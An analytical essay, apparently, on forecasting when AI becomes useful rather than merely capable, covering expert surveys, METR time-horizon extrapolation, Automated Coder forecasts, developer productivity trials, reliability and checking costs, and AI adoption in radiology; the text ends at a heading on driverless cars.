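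The explanation that matters most for usefulness is that respondents ignored the instruction about adoption. It is hard to imagine an occupation being automated without considering whether customers, employers and laws would allow it. *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results, raises the possibility that respondents expected people to bar AI from some jobs. If so, 2047 is a forecast of capability and 2116 is partly a forecast of adoption. If the gap comes from the order of the questions, neither date deserves much confidence. The survey results don't show which explanation is right, so the 69-year gap can't be read as the experts' estimate of how long adoption will take.

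Even the earlier date is a poor guide to when AI becomes useful, because a system can be worth using for one task long before machines outperform people at every task. The survey's questions about individual tasks are more relevant to users, but they are also about capability. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, even if none chooses to.

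AI Impacts published its newest survey round, from December 2024, in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of those problems.

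### A panel that answers every month

Most surveys of this kind question people once, about events so distant that nobody can check the answers for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, designed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to address both problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which computer scientists, economists and technologists give probabilities and explain their reasons. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, so the institute can compare the groups. By surveying the same panel repeatedly, the institute can also tell whether people change their minds. A new survey might produce a different date only because different people responded.

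Many LEAP questions are about quantities that an outside organisation will measure within a few years, such as a benchmark score, the revenue of AI companies or the share of work tasks that people do with AI. In spring 2026, panellists forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The evaluation organisation METR publishes measurements that will settle the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

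Some difficulties remain even when the resolution criterion is clear. The survey opened on 20 April, and METR added a new Anthropic model to its results on 8 May, before the survey closed, so later respondents had evidence that earlier ones lacked. Panellists may also spend little time on each question. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, describes his forecasts as rushed.

### The 23% that was not a probability

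Some LEAP questions are about the general state of the world, which no benchmark measures. One described several ways AI might have developed by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outperforms every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a helpful assistant without transformative effects. 2030 is unlikely to match any of these scenarios exactly, and people could argue indefinitely about which is closest.

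The institute asked the panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that a given scenario was the closest match. This gives the question a definite answer, because someone can count the votes, but it also means the panellists are predicting other people's opinions.

When the institute published its first results in November 2025, it wrote that experts gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance. This treated the answers as ordinary probabilities, but they were expected shares of votes. A panellist who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario in 2030, and that everyone else will choose something slower, would answer 23%. So would a panellist who thinks there is a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first is certain that the rapid scenario will not win the vote, while the second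 gives it a 23% chance of winning.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, including the blogger titotal, objected. The institute then changed both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The corrected version says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the rapid scenario is the closest match. It also says that the scenario matches "some of these claims". This qualification is important because a panellist could choose the scenario as the closest match even if AI had cured no cancers.

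The correction fixed the report, but the answers are still not probabilities. To learn what panellists think of the scenarios themselves, the institute would have to ask them directly, and the wording of that question would also affect the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), one of the critical posts, cites an earlier survey by the institute on existential risk, in which a change of wording altered people's estimates by a factor of 750,000.

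### What AI researchers know about use

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, who are experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that affect progress. When forecasting usefulness, AI researchers are likely to know only part of the cost comparison. They follow how often systems succeed at a task and what they cost to run, and they often hear about new methods first. They have no special knowledge of how long a nurse needs to check a translated consent form, what it costs a court to correct a mistake in a transcript, or how quickly an electrician can do a job unaided. People who do those jobs can estimate these quantities much better, but they may have little idea how good the systems will be in five years.

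The 2023 answers may reflect this limitation. When naming an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, respondents chose computing and mathematical jobs most often, with 91 answers, compared with 77 for the sciences, 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians, and 49 for management. They may be right, but people usually know the difficulties of their own work better than those of other people's, and a survey of nurses might have produced a different list.

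LEAP's mix of computer scientists and economists covers more of what a forecaster needs to know, particularly for questions about adoption. But neither group can say how long checking and repair take for a particular job.

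## Forecasting by extending a trend to a threshold

A forecaster can rely less on opinion by measuring past progress and extending the trend. The forecaster chooses a quantity with several years of measurements, fits its rate of growth, and names the level at which the technology becomes useful. The forecast date is when the fitted line reaches that level.

Solar power is a simple case. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. Since 1980 the price has fallen by about 10% a year. A forecaster can extend that trend to the price at which solar power undercuts other electricity, and enough is known about the costs of other power plants to make this threshold fairly easy to find. But the trend covers only the panels, and installation and other equipment have not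 become cheaper as fast. By comparison, experts' forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Forecasters now most often measure AI progress by the time horizon, which METR publishes for new models, though AI has no unit as natural as dollars per watt.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant for real work. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled people's working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimates it in four steps:

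1. It collects tasks, mostly in software engineering and AI research, that a program can mark as passed or failed.
2. It times people with relevant expertise as they do the tasks. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. If nobody has succeeded or tried, METR estimates the time.
3. It runs the model on the tasks, usually several times each.
4. It fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of the task's length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

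The curve can be written as

p/(1 − p) = (H/t)^k

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose H is 8 hours and k is 1. On 4-hour tasks the odds of success are 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. On 2-hour tasks they are 4 to 1, or 80%, so the 80% horizon is 2 hours. If k were 0.5, the 80% horizon would be half an hour. These horizons measure how long the tasks take a person, while the model itself may work for a few minutes.

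The figures for how long tasks take people are a weak point, especially for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

METR's standard analysis treats each task's length as exactly known. The blogger ErnestScribbler redid the analysis without this assumption in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same factor moves the trend line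 up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

Doubling the horizon also does not always take the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised estimates, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude Sonnet 3.7, from early 2025. Some of the rapid growth between them may have occurred because difficulty hardly rises over much of that range.

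### From a doubling time to a date

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, give METR's estimates for November 2026. Public models reach 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold a year. If that growth continues,

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present level)

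A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the present level, so reaching it takes log₂ 6.2 ≈ 2.6 doublings. The table compares the recent doubling time with METR's original estimate of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| Threshold | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

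These figures only illustrate how to calculate when a trend line would reach a given number of hours. They don't show when AI would become useful, because a system that finishes month-long tasks half the time might not be worth using for them.

Errors in the three inputs have different effects. Doubling the threshold or halving the present level adds one doubling time to the forecast, however distant the date. An error in the doubling time changes the whole interval proportionally, so it shifts distant dates more. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% also delays the date. If k is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so reaching the threshold takes two more doublings, or about seven more months at the recent rate.

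The present level is uncertain. METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for this estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do most of the tasks, which left few that were hard enough to locate its limit. The top of the interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, so if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a forecast that starts from the bottom gives a date about 13 months later than one that starts from the top.

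The doubling time depends on which years the forecaster includes and which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, using a new set of tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. At the three new doubling times, a time horizon of 27 hours would grow to a working year in 18 to 40 months.

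### How the error grows with lead time

Farmer and Lafond calculated the expected error of this kind of forecast. They assume the logarithm of the measured quantity follows a random walk with drift, meaning that at each step it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus random noise with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the changes over the last m steps, then extends that trend τ steps ahead.

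The forecast can miss for two reasons. New noise arrives at every future step, and because each shock is permanent, the shocks accumulate. After τ steps their variance is K²τ. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong. An average of m noisy steps has variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the average by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

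The second term becomes larger than the first once the forecast extends further ahead than the data go back. In a ten-year forecast based on five years of data, the main risk is error in the growth rate.

Transistor costs, for example, fell at a logarithmic rate of 0.50 a year, or about 39%, and K was 0.24. A forecaster using five years of data would have expected a 12-fold fall over the next five years, with a one-standard-deviation error of a factor of 2.1 either way. Over ten years, the expected fall is 148-fold and the error is a factor of 3.7. These figures treat K as known. If the forecaster has to estimate K from the same five yearly changes, the expected squared error doubles, because the formula gains a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3).

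A standard regression line treats each departure from the trend as temporary, so errors do not build up and the forecast looks more certain. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods. They tested it by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what happened. Using five steps of data at a time, they made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew much as their model predicted once they allowed for a tendency of good and bad years to cluster.

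However, their sample favours the method because they kept only the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. The 13 they dropped included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the beginning of the record would not have known which technologies to leave out.

For the time horizon, suppose that one step is 3.6 months, K is half a doubling, and the forecaster has eight steps of data. The standard error is then about three months for the date when the horizon reaches a working month, and about six months for a working year. The working-year forecast would therefore be roughly 22 months, give or take 6. The value of K is invented, but the formula's assumption of a constant growth rate is a larger problem.

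### When the trend itself changes

Doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven moves the working-year date by 21 months, far more than the six-month error in the example. The formula allows for a poor estimate of μ but assumes that μ stays the same. If μ drifts, errors can grow faster than the formula predicts, and collecting more old data may make the forecast worse.

Some of the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied changed course. Their formula does not model these breaks, but their hindcasts include them, and the breaks were not large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. It is uncertain how far that applies to AI. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, and the fastest in the data, DNA sequencing, became cheaper at a logarithmic rate of 0.84 a year, compared with 2.3 for tenfold annual growth.

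A speed-up in one field may not extend to others. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Developers have concentrated on these subjects, and a computer can check the answers, which makes the tasks convenient for training. A forecaster interested in nursing or contract law has less reason to use the faster rate.

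Small changes in the pace of doubling add up. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year in about 17 months, instead of 22 at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, it needs 29 months. The accelerating curve also passes every finite threshold within 36 months, because all its future doublings fit into that time. Forecasters who agree on all the data so far can therefore differ enormously about when high thresholds will be reached if they disagree about whether growth is accelerating.

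### A date for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used the time horizon to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define this as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Their AI Futures Model reaches a date in three stages:

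1. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
2. The model converts this horizon into "effective compute", a quantity that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms.
3. The model projects the growth of effective compute, including the extra speed that comes from AI helping with AI research, until it reaches the required amount.

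The forecaster gives a range of values for each uncertain input, and the model turns these ranges into a probability distribution over dates. The model extends the trend against effective compute instead of the calendar, so it can account for faster or slower growth in computing, unlike a line drawn through past release dates.

The first stage still requires a guess. Kokotajlo's median requirement was an 80% horizon of three years of work. Early in 2026 he cut it to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he had adopted, this change alone makes the date from the simple formula about six months earlier.

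By August the group had come to doubt the time horizon as an anchor. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how much the growth in horizons will accelerate, which has the large consequences described above. A software engineer's job includes deciding what to build and dealing with colleagues, which are hard to express as tasks with a fixed length and an automatic pass mark.

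### Coding speed-up and revenue

The group's preferred alternative is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so a simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, so counting from August 2026 gives a date of May 2028.

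The threshold is easier to estimate than it was with time horizons. Using 32, the median in the full AI Futures Model, instead of 20 adds less than four months. The starting point is now the harder number to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey gave an average of 4, but employees may overestimate how much faster they work. With the other two numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder is 33 months away if present uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

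The growth rate comes partly from the same surveys. Anthropic employees' estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the part above 1 grew from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Anthropic's newest model was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees exaggerate by a constant factor, forecasters can still estimate the growth rate fairly well from their answers, but not if enthusiasm for the tools has also been rising.

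Revenue provides a third anchor. The forecaster estimates what an AI company's annual revenue would be when its models could replace its engineers, and uses that amount to set the effective compute required. In the simplest version, if annual revenue is $10 billion and grows tenfold each year, it reaches $100 billion in one year and $1 trillion in two. Anthropic's revenue had been growing at about that rate when it passed $10 billion.

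Sales are easier to observe than engineers' productivity, and they show that customers are willing to pay. But sales also depend on prices, competition and the number of customers, so they can grow while the models stay the same. The level of sales that corresponds to an Automated Coder is again a guess. Such growth also has to slow as a company's sales approach the size of the markets it serves.

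The three anchors gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and the same model converted each anchor into a date.

All three also depend on the model's account of how AI speeds up research, which soon conflicted with a new estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from a METR assessment of Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by then at under 4%. One of the group's responses was to keep only the simulated histories that matched the new estimate. This makes the model fit the latest observation, but it also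 makes the forecast depend heavily on an estimate for which METR itself gave a wide range. The group also moved its dates earlier.

### Who chooses the threshold?

The main objection to trend extrapolation is that forecasters set the threshold by judgement, and most of the uncertainty often comes from that choice. METR can measure how fast a horizon grows, but no measurement shows that a 167-hour horizon is enough for a particular job and a 100-hour one isn't. A forecaster can therefore produce almost any date by changing the threshold, and the precise growth rate may make that date look better supported than it is.

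Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that the time horizon has flaws but consider it the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. Exponential growth also limits how much an error in the threshold changes the forecast date. At the November 2026 rate, two people whose thresholds differ by a factor of ten forecast dates only 12 months apart, and experts in a survey rarely agree that closely. This argument works when the thresholds differ by about a factor of ten, but it fails if no finite horizon is enough or if growth slows before the trend reaches the threshold.

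The method also assumes that an hour of benchmark work is equivalent to an hour on the job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence against this. According to Udinmwen's report on it, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons at 80% success and finds that those inferred from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones. The ratio is rough because Naam had to convert scores on a general capability index into time horizons. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any forecast date by five doublings, or about 18 months. If the gap is growing, as Naam argues, the forecaster needs a separate trend for real work.

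For some tasks, a forecaster can replace part of the judgement with a measurement. In the earlier example of a task that takes an hour by hand, the system had to succeed 17% of the time to save time if checking took 10 minutes, and 58% of the time if it took 35. Suppose that checking takes the same share of the work at every task length, and that k is 1. A model then saves time on tasks up to five times as long as its 50% horizon if checking is quick, but only up to about 0.7 times as long if checking is slow. People who check slowly therefore need a horizon seven times as long for the same task. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models become useful to them ten months later than to people who check quickly.

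## Why usefulness arrives at a different time from capability

A forecaster who knows how long a worker takes to check an AI system's output can estimate when the system will start to save that worker time. That figure is hard to get because people are poor judges of whether a tool saves them time, as METR found when it studied programmers using AI on their own projects.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

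*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers. All of them contributed regularly to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on theirs for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

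Each developer listed tasks they needed to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Developers could use any AI tool or none on 136 tasks, and had to work without generative AI on the other 110. When allowed AI, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. The tasks took two hours on average. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, but AI can increase those counts without getting more done. METR avoided this problem by having developers define the tasks before the coin toss and measuring how long each one took.

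| Source of the figure | Change in completion time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, but they wrongly expected AI to speed up their work, and months of experience barely changed their minds.

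Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Four of these fit easily into the break-even test, which compares the cost of running, checking and repairing with the cost of working by hand. The developers knew their projects very well, so working by hand was quick. The projects were large and complicated, and much of what contributors needed to know was unwritten, so the AI often failed. The AI's unreliability was also a separate explanation. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

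The test does not account for the remaining explanation, over-optimism. Developers who were allowed to use AI could also ignore it, so a developer who knew how much time it would really take would have used it only where it helped and would have lost no time. The test shows when a tool becomes worth using, but people may start using it well before then or long after.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from these results to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal. They also had early evidence that AI agents working alone could often write the core of a fix for these projects, but left out documentation, tests or the required formatting. A benchmark that ran only the core code might count such a fix as a success, even though the developer would still have to add what was missing.

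### The 2026 follow-up

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. The results, published in February (METR 2026), pointed to a speed-up, unlike those of the first experiment. Returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD 2026) estimates the overall speed-up at 6%, and at 12% for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, which suggests that they had some idea of where it would help.

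METR called its own data unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

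The missing tasks were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is larger than the measured one. It also thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to newer tools. There is still good reason to distrust users' own reports, because the developers in the first trial believed they were working faster when they were slower.

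In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This gap could arise if people use AI for jobs they would not have bothered to do by hand, which adds to the amount of work done but not much to its value. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, in the middle of the trial that measured a slowdown. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial.

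### Reliability

In the break-even test, reliability (p) is the share of attempts that succeed, which depends on how good the result has to be. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measured success at several levels of quality. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, keeping those that involve text and on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They gave examples of these tasks to 41 models, and people with experience of the work rated each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see it.

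An answer rated 1 to 3 needs to be mostly or completely redone, and one rated 4 to 6 is useful after editing. A 7 is "minimally sufficient", meaning the manager could use it as delivered. An 8 is as good as an average worker's answer, and a 9 is better. Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the best models reached minimally sufficient quality about 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% of the time by the third quarter of 2025.

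The title contrasts two ways progress could reach workers. In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve gradually on tasks of every length. Mertens and colleagues found a rising tide. Models' success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, a slope a quarter as steep as in METR's original time-horizon data. They suspect the results differ because METR concentrated on programming and research tasks with definite answers.

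Because the slope is so flat, requiring more reliability greatly shortens the time horizon. The best models already had a 60% success rate on tasks of an hour and a half at the start of the period, but throughout the period they reached 80% only on tasks of about five minutes or less.

Mertens and colleagues project that, if progress continues at the same pace, by 2030 the best models will give minimally sufficient answers to most of these tasks 88% to 97% of the time, and answers better than an average worker's 78% to 91% of the time. The higher standard therefore makes only a moderate difference by then. They don't expect success rates close to 100% until about 2035, even for answers of average quality.

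The delay comes from the shape of the fitted curve, which assumes that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor each year. Going from 60% to 70% in five quarters raises the odds from 1.5 to 2.33, a factor of about 1.42 a year. At that rate, going from 70% to 90% takes almost four years, and going from 90% to 99% takes nearly seven more.

Those last few percentage points determine whether anyone can stop checking. In the earlier example, the task takes 60 minutes by hand, and a 35-minute check catches every failure. Suppose redoing a failed attempt takes an hour, but an unnoticed failure does 50 hours' worth of damage.

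| Success rate | Average cost with checking | Average cost without checking |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 53 minutes | 900 minutes |
| 90% | 41 minutes | 300 minutes |
| 99% | 36 minutes | 30 minutes |

The system is useful with a person checking its work well before its success rate reaches 90%, but using it without a checker is worthwhile only above about 98.8%. At the pace above, it would reach that rate more than six years after passing 90%. Two forecasters could agree on every success rate and still differ by a decade about when AI "does the job" if only one of them expects a person to keep checking its work.

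Mertens and colleagues consider their projections to be at the fast end of the likely range, because limits on computing power could slow progress. But their data end in the third quarter of 2025, before the newest models. They also asked for no more than 700 words per task and gave the models all the information they needed, so the success rates don't account for the work of finding the right file or asking a colleague for clarification.

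### Checking and liability

Software for reading medical images has long created checking work that outweighed its benefits. In the 1990s companies developed programs that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-rays used to screen for breast cancer. In early trials, doctors were more accurate with the software than without it. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid doctors extra to use it. By 2010 doctors used it on about 74% of mammograms.

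Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that the software did poorly in ordinary clinics. Doctors at seven clinics that introduced it performed 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who saw the computer's marks found barely half of the cancers, while another group reading the same films without marks found 68%, apparently because many in the first group treated an unmarked film as clean. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018, after nearly two decades in which the software was used far more widely than its results justified.

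Curtis Langlotz, who directs a centre for medical AI at Stanford University, told Imaging Technology News that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are false alarms (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026).

Liability gives doctors another reason to check the software's work. A doctor who may have to answer for a missed tumour will look at the whole image again, however accurate the software is, and MedicalBrief reports that this double-checking could cancel out much of the saving. The simple break-even test leaves liability out because it assumes that checking catches every failure. To include it, a forecaster has to add the expected damages from missed failures and work out who would pay them. Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that no doctor has reviewed, which leaves the hospital to pay. The company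 behind IDx-DR, a program that screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, has promised to cover damages from the program's errors, but only for adults with good-quality photographs and no earlier diagnosis.

Regulation can determine whether a program is useful, regardless of its success rate. The US public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Checking the software's work then takes about as long as reading the scan by hand, so the software saves no reading time, however high its success rate. Legislators could make an existing program useful by changing this rule, and a forecaster who watched only benchmark scores would not anticipate that.

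### Radiology since Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, notes that Hinton said it might take as long as ten years, a qualification that many later accounts leave out. Ten years have now passed.

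For some narrow tasks, the capability came early. In 2017 a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Regulators later cleared hundreds of imaging products, but most look for one condition in one type of image. About 60% of the products deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, though these account for a minority of scans. A program's accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that didn't supply its training images.

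Demand for radiologists has grown. The number working in the United States rose by about 10% over the decade. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, and employers were advertising 7,469 jobs in May 2026. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. An ageing population and wider insurance coverage account for some of this, so the growth does not show that AI created the demand.

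A benchmark for reading images leaves out most of what radiologists do. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images, and the rest on tasks such as supervising scans, talking to other doctors and teaching. If AI read every image instantly and perfectly, and everything else took as long as before, a radiologist could handle at most about 1.6 times as many patients (1/(1 − 0.36)). This limit may be too low for many radiologists. A reader of the Works in Progress article pointed out that the study counted meals as working time, along with teaching and hands-on procedures that some radiologists never do.

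The break-even test also treats the number of tasks as fixed, but people may order more scans when scans become quicker. Around 2000, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At one hospital in Vancouver, the change raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch to digital images.

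In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025), Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* adds that he thought he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI and radiologists to interpret most images together. A forecast about image analysis alone is much easier to defend, but it would not have justified his advice to stop training radiologists, because that decision depends on the whole job. A hospital that had followed that advice would now be even shorter of staff.

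### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that AI has become useful in radiology comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

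| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers appearing between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the result meets the trial's main goal, which was to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure. The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

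The Swedish clinics saved this time by having one doctor instead of two read most mammograms. The older American software, by contrast, gave one doctor extra marks to check. The Swedish system would save much less time in an American clinic where a single radiologist already reads each mammogram, because there is no second reading to remove. The cost of the old way of working, h in the break-even test, therefore differs between the two countries.

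The trial also shows how long it can take to establish that a system is useful. The women joined between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers then waited two years to see which cancers screening had missed. By the time the results appeared in January 2026, the trial's software had been in use for several years. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening. A hospital elsewhere that waits for this kind of evidence will have to base its purchase on a test of older software.

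### Driverless cars

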